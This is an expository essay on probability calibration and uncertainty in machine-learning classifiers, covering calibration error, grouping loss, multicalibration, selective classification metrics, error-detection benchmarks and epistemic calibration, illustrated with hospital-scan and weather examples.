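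Very narrow bins have the opposite problem. With one case per bin, the share correct is always 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier that gives 0.8 every time would have an ECE of about 0.32. In a review, appliedAI, a German AI organisation, warns that the estimate depends heavily on the binning scheme. It adds that the usual plot of accuracy against stated probability does not show how many cases each bin contains, so a large gap may involve very few cases.

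### What a calibrated probability is good for

A calibrated classifier's probabilities match, on average, how often the predicted outcomes occur, so people can use them to make decisions. If a hospital has 1,000 scans that the classifier gives a 0.02 probability of illness, and it is calibrated on them, 20 of the patients are ill. Suppose that missing an ill patient is 100 times as bad as following up a healthy one. Clearing all the scans would do 2,000 units of harm and following them all up would do 980, so the hospital should follow them all up, even if it doesn't know which 20 patients are ill.

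Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, turns this reasoning into a theorem. He uses a general definition, under which predictions are calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur:

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

If a classifier's probabilities are calibrated within every group of cases whose outcomes have the same value to the decision-maker, the sum of the expected utilities equals the total utility the decision-maker will actually receive. If this calibration holds for each of two policies, the policy with the higher expected total will actually do better. The proof only rearranges sums and doesn't assume that any case has a true probability. Approximate calibration gives approximately correct totals.

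The condition about equal value is easy to overlook. If missing a tumour is much worse in a 30-year-old than in a 90-year-old, the hospital needs the sums to match in each age group, because all 20 ill patients might be young. The theorem also concerns the cases on which the hospital will act, whereas a test measures calibration on earlier cases, so using the test result requires assuming that the new cases resemble the old ones.

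Calibration is a poor measure of how useful the probabilities are. If 10% of a hospital's patients have the disease, a program that ignores the scan and gives every patient a probability of 0.1 is perfectly calibrated. Conversely, a program that always favours the right class but gives it a probability of only 0.51 is badly calibrated, even though all its classifications are correct. The first program lacks what is usually called *resolution*, the ability to give different probabilities to cases that differ. *Predictions as statements and decisions* illustrates this lack with forecasts that fail to distinguish odd-numbered from even-numbered cases.

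### Differences hidden behind one score

A classifier can have some resolution and still treat very different patients alike. In World 1, where every scan has a true chance of 0.8, and in World 2, where 800 scans are certain positives and 200 are certain negatives, a score of 0.8 is equally well calibrated. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, give an intermediate case. A calibrated program assigns a group of people a 0.6 probability of cancer, but everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of another subgroup does. (The subgroups must be the same size for the average to come out at 0.6.)

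A proper scoring rule registers these differences, but mixes them with everything else. Take the squared difference between the stated probability of disease and the outcome. Write $Q$ for the true probability given the scan, and $C$ for the share of positives among all the cases with the same score. The average penalty then has three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}(S-Y)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(S-C)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}(C-Q)^2}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,Q(1-Q)}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

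The *calibration loss* comes from scores that don't match the share of positives among the cases that receive them. The *grouping loss* comes from differences in true probability among cases that share a score. The *irreducible loss* would remain even if every score equaled the true probability.

| Situation | Calibration | Grouping | Irreducible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, score 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
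| World 1, score 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| World 2, score 0.8 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Cancer subgroups, score 0.6 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.24 |

The two worlds have the same total and the same calibration loss, so a hospital can't use either number to determine which world it is in. Measuring accuracy as well doesn't help. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a calibrated classifier that has the best possible accuracy but never outputs a true probability. To reach that accuracy, it only needs each output to fall on the same side of the decision threshold as the true probability.

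Developers can reduce calibration loss by *recalibration*, which passes the scores through a function fitted on labelled cases, so that a score of 0.9 might become 0.8. Recalibration does not separate patients who received the same score. Reducing grouping loss requires the classifier to use information it currently ignores.

Measuring grouping loss exactly requires $Q$, which nobody knows, but we can find a lower bound. Suppose a classifier gives 0.7 to a set of cases, 70% of which are positive. If splitting the set in half by some input feature gives 60% positives in one half and 80% in the other, the grouping loss at that score is at least $0.1^2 = 0.01$. Differences within each half could make it larger.

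Perez-Lebel and colleagues choose the split with a decision tree, which looks for the feature values that best separate positives from negatives. They fit the tree on one part of the data and count positives on the other, so that fitting noise doesn't inflate the estimate. They then subtract the false grouping loss that comes from chance differences between small regions and from binning. Binning contributes because scores of 0.72 and 0.78 in the same bin would look like hidden variation even if both were exactly right. In simulations with known true probabilities, the corrected bound came close to the real grouping loss when the regions were fine enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

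They applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of the networks had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, was calibrated overall after correction, but was strongly overconfident on one part of the images and underconfident on the rest. The splits seemed to reflect the images' realism or type of rendition. A vision transformer with slightly better accuracy had less grouping loss, so the problem isn't just accuracy. The researchers found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

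Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model they trained to match questions to five topics. They tested it on those five topics and on five new ones, and detected grouping loss only on the new topics. Recalibration did not remove the loss.

Detecting no grouping loss on familiar inputs is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the scores there are close to the true probabilities. The method gives only a lower bound, and its tree splits inputs using features from the network's second-to-last layer. In World 2, the deciding detail is in the pixels. If the network discards that detail before this layer, the tree can't split on it, and the estimate will be near zero even though the true grouping loss is 0.16.

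### Passing the test without knowing anything

The base-rate program has to know the base rate, but in 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing even that. Dawid's theorem guarantees calibration only in the forecaster's own opinion, while their result guarantees actual calibration, even for a forecaster with no opinion about the weather. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) summarizes the result as showing that even an uninformed forecaster can construct a calibrated strategy for any stochastic process.

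The strategy relies on randomising. In one version, the forecaster uses only the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and records how often it rained on the days given each value. If some value's record is accurate so far, the forecaster uses that value. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring values, say 0.4 and 0.5, such that it has rained on more than 40% of the days given 0.4 and on less than 50% of the days given 0.5. This is because it can't have rained on less than 0% of the days given 0, or on more than 100% of the days given 1, so the direction of the error has to change somewhere in between. The forecaster then picks one of the two values at random.

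A rainy day makes the record worse if the forecaster picked 0.4 and better if the forecaster picked 0.5. A dry day does the reverse. If the forecaster chooses randomly between the two with the right odds, the expected harm and benefit nearly cancel whatever the weather does, and a finer grid makes the remaining error smaller. Oakes's adversary defeats a forecaster whose next forecast is predictable, but here the weather is settled before the random choice.

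Later authors extended this to tests that check calibration on many selections of days, such as odd-numbered days or days after rain. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general theorem. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, explain that it covers any test that someone who knew the true probabilities would be likely to pass. For every such test, a forecaster who doesn't know the probabilities has a strategy for passing with at least the probability guaranteed to one who does. The proof shows that the strategy exists without constructing it.

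Some tests do expose ignorance, and one way to design them is to compare forecasters. Suppose it rains on 80% of summer days and 20% of winter days. One forecaster always gives 0.5, while another gives 0.8 in summer and 0.2 in winter. If the seasons are equally long, both are calibrated over the year. But on summer days, when the first gave 0.5 and the second gave 0.8, it rained 80% of the time. Feinberg and Stewart's *cross-calibration* test, which *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes, uses this idea. An informed expert is guaranteed to pass it whatever the others do. If one of the experts tested is informed, an ignorant one has no chance of passing except on a topologically small set of weather processes. As with Belot's result, this doesn't show how often such processes occur.

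Incentives might also separate experts from charlatans. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, prove that if expertise consists only in knowing the probabilities, every charlatan would also accept any contract that every expert would accept. This result no longer holds if experts can gather more information. Under the paper's contract, the forecaster receives a payment, names the outcome that seems least likely, and pays a penalty if it happens.

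In an example with two outcomes, a contract pays 37 and carries a possible penalty of 80. A charlatan who thinks both outcomes equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time and so loses 3 on average. An expert who spends 5 on a pilot study lowers that chance to 3/8 and gains 2 on average. A charlatan who is sure enough of one outcome would still accept the contract, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can turn away every charlatan.

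Foster and Vohra's strategy requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast, so a classifier with fixed weights can't use it on patients whose diagnoses arrive months later. Their result still shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing nothing about what causes the outcomes. A tester who wants evidence of knowledge also has to check resolution, for instance by comparing the classifier's average penalty with that of the base-rate program or a rival.

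### Calibration within many subgroups

An obvious response to grouping loss is to demand calibration within subgroups as well as overall. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced in 2018, starts from a collection of groups, which may overlap: women, patients over 70, women over 70, scans from a certain machine. For every group $G$ in the collection and every score $v$, it requires that

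$$P(Y = 1 \mid S = v,\ X \in G) \approx v$$

where $X$ is the patient's scan and record. Always giving the base rate now fails as soon as any group in the collection has a different rate. In World 1, where all scans have the same true chance, the 0.8 classifier passes for every possible group. In World 2 it fails if the collection contains a group, such as scans with a certain texture, in which the certain positives are more common than elsewhere.

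Dwork and colleagues show that this requirement is equivalent to passing a certain kind of audit. A medical board receives patients' files together with the program's predictions. Some files contain the real outcome, and others contain one that a computer generated by tossing a coin weighted by the prediction. If the board can't tell real outcomes from generated ones using any of its methods, the predictions are *outcome indistinguishable* for those methods. For example, suppose only 60% of women over 70 with a score of 0.8 are ill. A board that looks at this group will find more illness in the generated files than in the real ones. Each board corresponds to a closely related collection of groups, and vice versa.

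Building such a classifier is possible in theory. The developer looks for a group and score where the share of positives doesn't match the score, corrects the predictions for those patients, and repeats. If those patients make up 20% of the total, moving their score from 0.8 to the correct 0.6 lowers the average squared error by 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.008. The error can't fall below zero, so the procedure must stop after a limited number of corrections. The size of the final program depends on how complicated the tests are and how much error they tolerate, not on how complex the disease is.

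In practice, the amount of data limits how well a tester can check calibration within groups. To measure the share of positives at a score of 0.8 with a standard error of 0.013, a tester needs 1,000 patients in each group with about that score. With 50 patients, the standard error is 0.057, so the tester might easily miss a true rate of 0.7. With hundreds of groups, some will also look miscalibrated by chance.

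Even unlimited data would leave a further gap, because the collection can include only groups that someone can identify. Dwork and colleagues consider a population in which half the people are certain positives and half are certain negatives, but no efficient computation can tell the halves apart. Predicting 0.5 for everyone then passes every feasible test. More data about each person, such as a blood test result, might separate the halves, and the same predictions would then fail.

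### Calibration relative to a class of tests

Some researchers conclude from this that calibration is always relative. *A Relativistic Perspective of Reliability in Machine Learning*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, replaces the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty with two kinds of coherence. A forecaster is *internally coherent* if its prices allow no Dutch book, and *externally coherent* if a Sceptic with limited information can't make money by betting against it. Reliability is then relative to the available models, the Sceptic and the data, not to a true underlying distribution.

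Verma, in *A Relativistic Perspective of Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives a longer version of the argument with the same seasonal weather as above. A forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 every day. A Sceptic who knows only that it rains on half of all days can't profit from these forecasts. A Sceptic who knows the season can bet on rain in summer and against it in winter, and wins four bets out of five at even odds. If she stakes a fifth of her money each day, it grows by about 11% a day in the long run. Only the Sceptic's information differs between the two cases. Verma adds that a Sceptic's profit shows that the forecasts are poor, but a failure to profit may only show that the Sceptic is weak.

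This seems right about calibration itself, and it follows almost directly from the definition. A hospital that is told a classifier is calibrated should ask which patients and groups the test covered. Höltgen's theorem suggests starting with the groups in which an error has different consequences.

The proposal to drop the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty needs more support than this. A tester limited to certain information can't distinguish World 1 from World 2, but a hospital deciding whether to pay for a better classifier has a reason to care which one it is in, because a better classifier could remove all the errors in World 2 and none in World 1. The relativist can describe that difference as whether some stronger Sceptic with access to the same scans could profit. But this description covers Sceptics nobody has built yet, so it doesn't rest on the available tests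 alone.

### The Bayesian objection

A different objection, from Bayesians, is that zero is sometimes the wrong target for calibration error. Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, argues that the usual check treats the test labels as independent given the inputs, whereas under a Bayesian model they all depend on the same unknown weights. The labels in the earlier example are dependent in this way, because two equally likely models give every scan of a certain type 0.9 and 0.1. The mean prediction is 0.5, and the calibration error expected under the posterior is near 0.4.

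In Gopal's own example, an unknown mean $\theta$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each observation is normal with mean $\theta$ and variance 1. Averaged over $\theta$, an observation has mean 0 and variance 2, so one would expect half of all observations to fall below zero. If $\theta$ is 0.5, which is quite plausible under the model, only about 31% do. The calibration error persists however much test data there is, even though the model is right. If the observations instead come independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, the calibration error is zero but the model is wrong, because no value of $\theta$ produces that distribution.

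He proposes a *posterior predictive check* instead of the comparison with zero. The tester draws one model from the posterior, uses it to generate a label for every test case, and calculates the calibration error of the mean prediction on these artificial labels. Repeating this many times gives the range of errors expected under the posterior, and the classifier passes if its real error falls inside that range. With 1,000 scans of the type above, the artificial errors cluster around 0.4. The classifier therefore passes if 900 of the real patients are ill, which gives an error of 0.4, and fails if 500 are ill, which gives an error of zero.

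In one experiment, Gopal trained an ensemble of 50 networks on simulated data that omitted a range of inputs, then tested it on that range. The ensemble passed when he generated all the labels from one randomly chosen member, but failed when he chose a new member for each case, which makes the labels independent. He also re-examined image classifiers on photographs that had been blurred or otherwise corrupted. Calibration error grew as zoom blur became more severe, but stayed within the expected range for both an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. For some other corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, the error exceeded the expected range.

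The objection is sound as a point about inference. A large calibration error doesn't refute a posterior that predicted it, and everyone, Bayesian or not, should compare an observed error with what chance would produce in a sample of that size. The more correlated the errors are across test cases, the further the expected calibration error exceeds ordinary chance, and the less surprising a large gap is. Suppose the test set contains 100 equally common types of scan, and the true rate for each type is independently equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. The overall share of positives should then fall within about 0.04 of 0.5 most of the time.

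However, the check is a poor guide to whether a hospital should use the classifier. In the example with 900 ill patients, a hospital that follows up only scans above 0.6 would send all 900 home. The posterior had given such an outcome a probability of one half, but that would not reduce the harm to the patients.

A classifier also passes easily if its posterior spreads its weight over very different models, because this produces a wide range of simulated errors. In the image experiments, a classifier passes if the real error falls anywhere within that range. On the simulated data, Monte Carlo dropout passed with a range more than three times as wide as the ensemble's. Gopal recognises this problem and prefers narrower ranges among the models that pass, and he applies a stricter 95% range in his experiments on tabular data.

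The two sides would also agree on what to do once the labels arrive. If about 90% of these patients are ill, a Bayesian update soon moves the mean prediction close to 0.9, and a non-Bayesian developer would recalibrate the score towards the same value. Gopal concedes that low calibration error can remain a goal, just as high accuracy is, even for a model whose uncertainty makes some error likely.

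## What it shows when uncertainty rises with error

A hospital that plans to send uncertain scans to a radiologist needs a classifier that assigns high uncertainty to the scans it misclassifies. This property, the uncertainty-error correlation, depends only on how the uncertainty score ranks the cases. The score can be the spread of an ensemble's predictions, the entropy of the mean prediction, or one minus the probability of the top class.

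Suppose a hospital's classifier labels 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. The hospital passes the 200 most uncertain scans to a radiologist, and 60 of the errors are among them. The classifier labels the other 800 and gets 40 wrong, so its error rate on the scans it handles falls from 10% to 5%. Choosing the 200 scans at random would have caught about 20 errors and left the rate at about 10%.

### Measuring the ranking

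A classifier's *coverage* is the share of cases it answers, and its *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Here are four points on this classifier's curve.

| Coverage | Cases answered | Errors among them | Selective risk | Undetected errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
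| 80% | 800 | 40 | 5% | 4 |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 1 |
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1% | 0.2 |

A perfect ordering would rank all 100 errors as the most uncertain predictions, so selective risk would be zero up to 90% coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance from this ideal the selective-classification gap. In this example, the gap is five percentage points at 80% coverage.

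The *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC) averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower values are better. Because a more accurate classifier starts from a lower curve, some researchers subtract the lowest AURC possible for the given classifier. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) defines this difference as the excess AURC.

Another measure is the *area under the ROC curve* for detecting errors, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, counting ties as half. A useless score gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. If the order of predictions within each band of the table is random, this classifier gets about 0.79.

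*Rank correlation* replaces each score by its position in the ordering and correlates the positions with the errors. On a large test set without ties, it follows from the AUROC, $A$, and the error rate, $q$:

$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,q(1-q)}\;\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.31, which is stronger than it looks because even a perfect ordering reaches only 0.52 with 10% errors. With 1% errors, the maximum is 0.17. Rank correlations from classifiers with different error rates are therefore hard to compare.

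AUROC doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't measure how many errors there are. Suppose a second classifier is identical except that it misclassifies 50 more of the 200 most uncertain scans. It is worse for patients, yet its AUROC rises from 0.79 to 0.86 because the extra errors are easy to detect from their high uncertainty.

AURC counts both accuracy and ranking, but Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that it gives disproportionate weight to the most confident errors. An error on the most confident case enters the selective risk at every level of coverage, and at low coverage it is divided by very few cases. With 1,000 cases, it adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error in the middle of the ordering. Traub and colleagues instead divide the number of errors among the accepted cases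 by the total number of cases, as in the last column of the table, and average the result over all levels of coverage. Under their measure, the most confident error counts twice as much as the middle one.

### Good ranking without calibration, and the reverse

Changing the scores without changing their order leaves every ranking measure the same. Suppose a classifier gives its top class 0.95 on 500 scans, of which 475 are correct, and 0.75 on another 500, of which 375 are correct. It is calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.70. If 0.95 becomes 0.999 and 0.75 becomes 0.99, the AUROC is still 0.70 and the hospital would pass on the same scans, but the expected calibration error rises from zero to 0.14.

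The base-rate program is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every scan the same score. Its AUROC is therefore 0.5, and using the score to choose which scans to defer catches no more errors than choosing at random.

Recalibration, for this reason, does little for selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot found that methods which rescale the scores monotonically rarely change the ranking much, and that improving it takes richer features or several models. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a version of the same analysis, claims that such methods cannot reduce the gap at all. That is true if the rescaling acts on the score itself. Temperature scaling, a popular method, instead raises all the class probabilities to the same power and renormalizes them to sum to one, which can change the ranking of predictions when there are three or more classes. For example, squaring and renormalizing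 turns (0.88, 0.12, 0) into a top probability of 0.982 and (0.86, 0.07, 0.07) into 0.987, reversing their order.

A change of hospital can also shift a classifier's scores while leaving its ranking of patients intact. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at another. At the second hospital, one network still ranked patients with an enlarged heart above those without one fairly well, with a diagnostic AUROC above 0.82. But with the threshold set at the first hospital, it found only 14% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 41% before the move.

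Researchers sometimes use "calibrated" for both properties. Krishnan and Tickoo, in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*, describe a well-calibrated model as one that is confident when it is accurate and uncertain when it is not. They measure this by the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. In the opening example, 760 predictions are accurate and certain and 60 are inaccurate and uncertain, so the score is 0.82. The same classifier would score 0.90 if it marked nothing as uncertain.

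A classifier that is appropriately uncertain about some cases also can't get a perfect score. If a calibrated classifier gives its predictions on a group of cases a probability of 0.6, 60% of them will be correct, and those correct predictions lower its score if 0.6 counts as uncertain. Krishnan and Tickoo reported that training with a smooth version of this measure improved calibration, which may well be true, but the measure itself doesn't test calibration.

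### Noisy cases and unfamiliar cases

Pignet, Regniez and Klein (2024) proved in *Legitimate ground-truth-free metrics for deep uncertainty classification scoring* that, with two classes, a score reaches the highest possible AUROC exactly when it orders cases by their true probability of misclassification. Nobody can observe those probabilities, but a tester needs only ordinary labels to compute the AUROC. The theorem supports operational criteria, and is close to an ideal justification of them for a hospital deciding which scans to pass on.

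A high AUROC doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from noise or from ignorance, since either can cause misclassifications. In the opening example, the classifier is wrong on 60 of the 200 scans that the hospital passes on. All 200 could be blurred scans that look alike, from a group of patients of whom 30% have the less likely diagnosis, so that any reader of the images would be wrong as often. Or they could all come from a scanner that was missing from the training data. The images might then contain enough information for every diagnosis, but the classifier misreads 30% of them. The risk-coverage curve, the AUROC and the rank correlation are identical in the two cases, although only the scanner errors are avoidable.

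Rabanser and Papernot separate the two causes in theory. They bound the selective-classification gap by a sum of terms for label noise, the limits of the model, ranking errors, and the finite size of the test set, plus an allowance for distribution shift and imperfect training. At 80% coverage, the classifier that gives every scan 0.8 has the same 20-point gap in World 1, where the errors are pure chance, and in World 2, where the image determines every label. Under their formula, the whole gap comes from noise in World 1 and from ranking error in World 2. However, a tester would need the true class probabilities to compute those terms.

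Pignet and colleagues also propose a second measure, which is highest for scores that rank cases by how little probability the classifier gives to the label that is in fact more likely. This measure also mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Such scores are high when the classifier confidently prefers the wrong label, which reflects epistemic uncertainty, but they are also fairly high when it correctly gives 0.55 to a label whose true chance is 0.55, which reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

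### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

An ensemble's spread can flag errors only when its members disagree. Networks trained on the same scans tend to learn the same misleading cues, such as a mark that one hospital prints on images from its cancer ward. If five networks all rely on the mark, they might give a healthy patient from that ward probabilities of cancer of 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.95. The spread is almost zero, so the classifier answers instead of abstaining.

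Suppose five networks each sort the same 1,000 scans into two classes, and each is wrong on 100. If their errors are independent, all five agree on about 590 scans, and practically all of those predictions are correct. If instead 50 of each network's errors fall on the same 50 scans and the rest are independent, the networks agree on about 775 scans, and 50 of those predictions, or 6.5%, are wrong.

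The majority vote corrects nearly all of the independent errors, since three networks seldom make one on the same scan, but it corrects none of the shared errors. The ensemble therefore makes about 51 errors, about half as many as a single network, and its members are unanimous on 50 of them. Disagreement between members gives almost no warning of these errors, and its AUROC for detecting them is about 0.4, which is worse than chance.

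Real ensembles will usually fall somewhere between these extremes. Spread measures how far the members scatter around their own average, and that average can be wrong. Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, recounts an argument by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete because they capture the variance of the predictions but miss the bias. A Bayesian posterior has the same weakness when its most probable models all share a mistake.

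### The 2022 benchmark and later tests

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) directly compared 13 scores for detecting classifier errors on six image datasets. Several research communities had been developing such scores, each with its own tests. The simplest score was the top-class softmax probability. Others came from Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes per image, from an extra network called ConfidNet that learns to predict how reliable the classifier is, and from methods designed to spot images unlike the training data. The tests covered familiar images, images with 15 kinds of corruption such as blur, new varieties of known classes, and classes absent from training. The main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC).

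The table shows some of the results for convolutional networks, as average selective risk in percent. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and CAMELYON contains biomedical images. In the last column, a network trained on the ten kinds of object in CIFAR-10 is also tested on photographs of house numbers, which it should reject.

| Score | CIFAR-100, familiar | CAMELYON, familiar | CAMELYON, new varieties | CIFAR-10 with house numbers |
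|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 42.9 |
| Same, averaged over dropout passes | 6.7 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 43.8 |
| Spread over dropout passes (mutual information) | 7.7 | 0.7 | 16.4 | 45.3 |
| ConfidNet | 7.3 | 0.5 | 13.2 | 42.7 |
| Deep Gamblers (learned abstention) | 9.0 | 0.4 | 21.8 | 42.2 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no method from the literature beat the simple softmax baselines across a realistic range of failures, though some did best on individual tests. Deep Gamblers was the best of these five on familiar CAMELYON images but the worst once new varieties appeared. Methods for spotting unusual images did best only when the new images were unrelated to the original task, as with the house numbers.

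ConfidNet is also a real example of the problem with AUROC. It had a higher AUROC than averaging over dropout passes on both CIFAR datasets, but the networks trained with dropout were more accurate and had a lower AURC on familiar images.

The more interesting comparison for the dispute over Bayesian uncertainty is among the dropout methods, which use the same networks and the same 50 passes. On familiar images from all six datasets, the top-class probability of the mean prediction detected a convolutional network's errors better than the spread did. Jaeger and colleagues also expected mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy formula, to do well on new classes, because the network had not been trained on them. But on the 11 tests with these classes, it beat the aleatoric part twice, tied once and lost eight times with convolutional networks, and it never won with vision transformers.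 They concluded that these tests could not distinguish the two types of uncertainty.

They also found that rounding could spoil a ranking. Very confident networks produce many top-class probabilities so close to 1 that standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to exactly 1, which leaves them tied. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95. The rounding changes each probability by less than one part in a million, so it has practically no effect on calibration.

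The benchmark is partly dated. Its convolutional networks were small even for 2022, and three of its four authors later joined Traub in criticising AURC, the measure they had recommended. Traub and colleagues reported that replacing AURC with their own measure substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets, so the exact 2022 ranking deserves little weight.

The softmax baseline still does well in later tests. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) examined the alternative of trusting a prediction if small changes to the image don't alter it. They rotated, blurred and brightened images, among other changes, and recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same and how far its probability moved. On clean images, the resulting score detected errors less well than the top-class probability in every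 family of models. For one group of convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

Their explanation is that a small change can flip a prediction only if it moves the network's raw scores enough to close the gap between the top two classes, and the network's ordinary output already contains that gap. Among images with the same gap, how far the scores moved predicted errors barely better than chance (AUROC 0.515). On a retinal imaging task, many wrong predictions were also perfectly stable, much as the members of an ensemble can agree on an error.

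The stability score did help when the softmax probability itself was distorted. It detected errors better on images with added noise, and it separated ordinary images from ones an attacker had altered with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for the top-class probability.

Chapagai and colleagues tested error detection with two networks on X-rays from three sites in two countries. The distance between a network's score and its decision threshold was the best single predictor of false alarms in five of the six combinations of network and site, but its AUROC in those five was only 0.65 to 0.69. At the Vietnamese site, 57% of one network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half farthest from the threshold still left 42% false, so this distance is not good enough to rely on.

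### Epistemic calibration

If the mean prediction already detects errors this well, what should the spread add? Hoarau proposes a criterion for second-order predictions that gives a surprising answer. The tester groups together the cases that received exactly the same second-order prediction, meaning the same whole distribution. The classifier is *epistemically calibrated* if, in every such group, the share of positives equals the mean prediction. Writing $\Pi(X)$ for the second-order prediction on case $X$, and $\bar h$ for the mean of a particular distribution $\Psi$, the condition is

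$$P(Y = 1 \mid \Pi(X) = \Psi) = \bar h \quad \text{for every } \Psi$$

This is stricter than ordinary calibration of the mean, which pools all cases with a mean prediction of 0.7 whether or not the ensemble's members agree on them. It resembles multicalibration, with groups defined by the ensemble's predictions.

By Hoarau's theorem, the spread of an epistemically calibrated classifier's distribution adds no information about the label once the mean prediction is known. When the mean is 0.7, the share of positives is 0.7 whether the distribution is narrow or wide, so learning the spread cannot change the probability of a positive label.

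Suppose an ensemble violates the criterion by giving two equally large groups of scans a mean of 0.7 when their rates of illness differ. In the first group, the members' predictions are close together and 80% of the patients are ill. In the second, the predictions are far apart and 60% are ill. The mean is calibrated overall, and the spread helps predict error, since the classifier's positive predictions are wrong 20% of the time in the first group and 40% in the second. But the spread is informative only because the mean is wrong in each group. If a developer changed the two means to 0.8 and 0.6, the spread would provide no further information about error.

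Spread and error can still be correlated under the theorem. If the members of an epistemically calibrated ensemble agree closely on cases with a mean of 0.95 and disagree on cases with a mean of 0.6, errors will be more common where the spread is large, but a hospital could detect those errors equally well from the means. Because the theorem concerns a single label, the spread may still indicate how much the mean would change with more data, or whether errors are likely to occur together.

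If the spread of a classifier's predictions helps detect errors even after accounting for their mean, that is evidence that the mean is faulty. This is a problem for anyone who treats such help as proof of good epistemic uncertainty. The effect is still useful to know about because real classifiers do have faulty means.

### What Hoarau's error measure tests

To measure departures from the criterion, Hoarau restates it in terms of the spread. For a group of cases with the same second-order prediction, let $r$ be the share of positives and $h_1, \dots, h_K$ the members' predictions. Epistemic calibration holds if the average squared distance from these predictions to $r$ equals their variance. The proposed error is the absolute difference between the two quantities, averaged over cases. Hoarau interprets a small error as a sign that the reported uncertainty matches the members' actual spread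 around the truth.

However, the average squared distance always splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r - h_k)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (h_k - \bar h)^2}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{(r - \bar h)^2}_{\text{squared error of the mean}}$$

Hoarau's proof shows that subtracting the variance leaves only the squared error of the mean. In the example above, let the members be 0.65 and 0.75 in the first group and 0.4 and 1.0 in the second.

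| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Average squared distance to it | 0.0125 | 0.10 |
| Variance of the members | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Difference | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The variance is 36 times as large in the second group, but the mean is wrong by 0.1 in both groups, so the error is the same. The comparison uses the spread only to group cases and doesn't test its size.

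In practice, few cases share exactly the same predictions from every member, so Hoarau uses a clustering algorithm to group cases with similar predictions into bins. This gives the *expected epistemic calibration error*, or EECE, which approaches the true value as the bins shrink and the number of cases and members grows. In an experiment on simulated data with 10,000 test cases, about 200 bins gave a good estimate.

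On two overlapping clouds of simulated points, a Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly epistemically calibrated, as expected when its assumptions hold. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, was the worst calibrated of the methods with a genuine second-order prediction. The forest's EECE fell from 0.07 with ten training points to 0.007 with more than 50, and rose almost tenfold as Hoarau added noise.

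Hoarau then turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, such as "truck or not", using compressed versions of the images. Monte Carlo dropout and the related DropConnect method did well, with an EECE of 0.01 or less on every task. An ensemble of ten networks also did well. The random forest did worst, scoring about 0.04. Bayesian logistic regression had the next-worst average, but only because it scored 0.24 on the truck task. Its EECE on each of the other nine tasks rounded to 0.00.

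These figures are smaller than the errors behind them because the measure squares each error. In the two-group example, a mean that is wrong by 0.1 everywhere gives a squared error of only 0.01.

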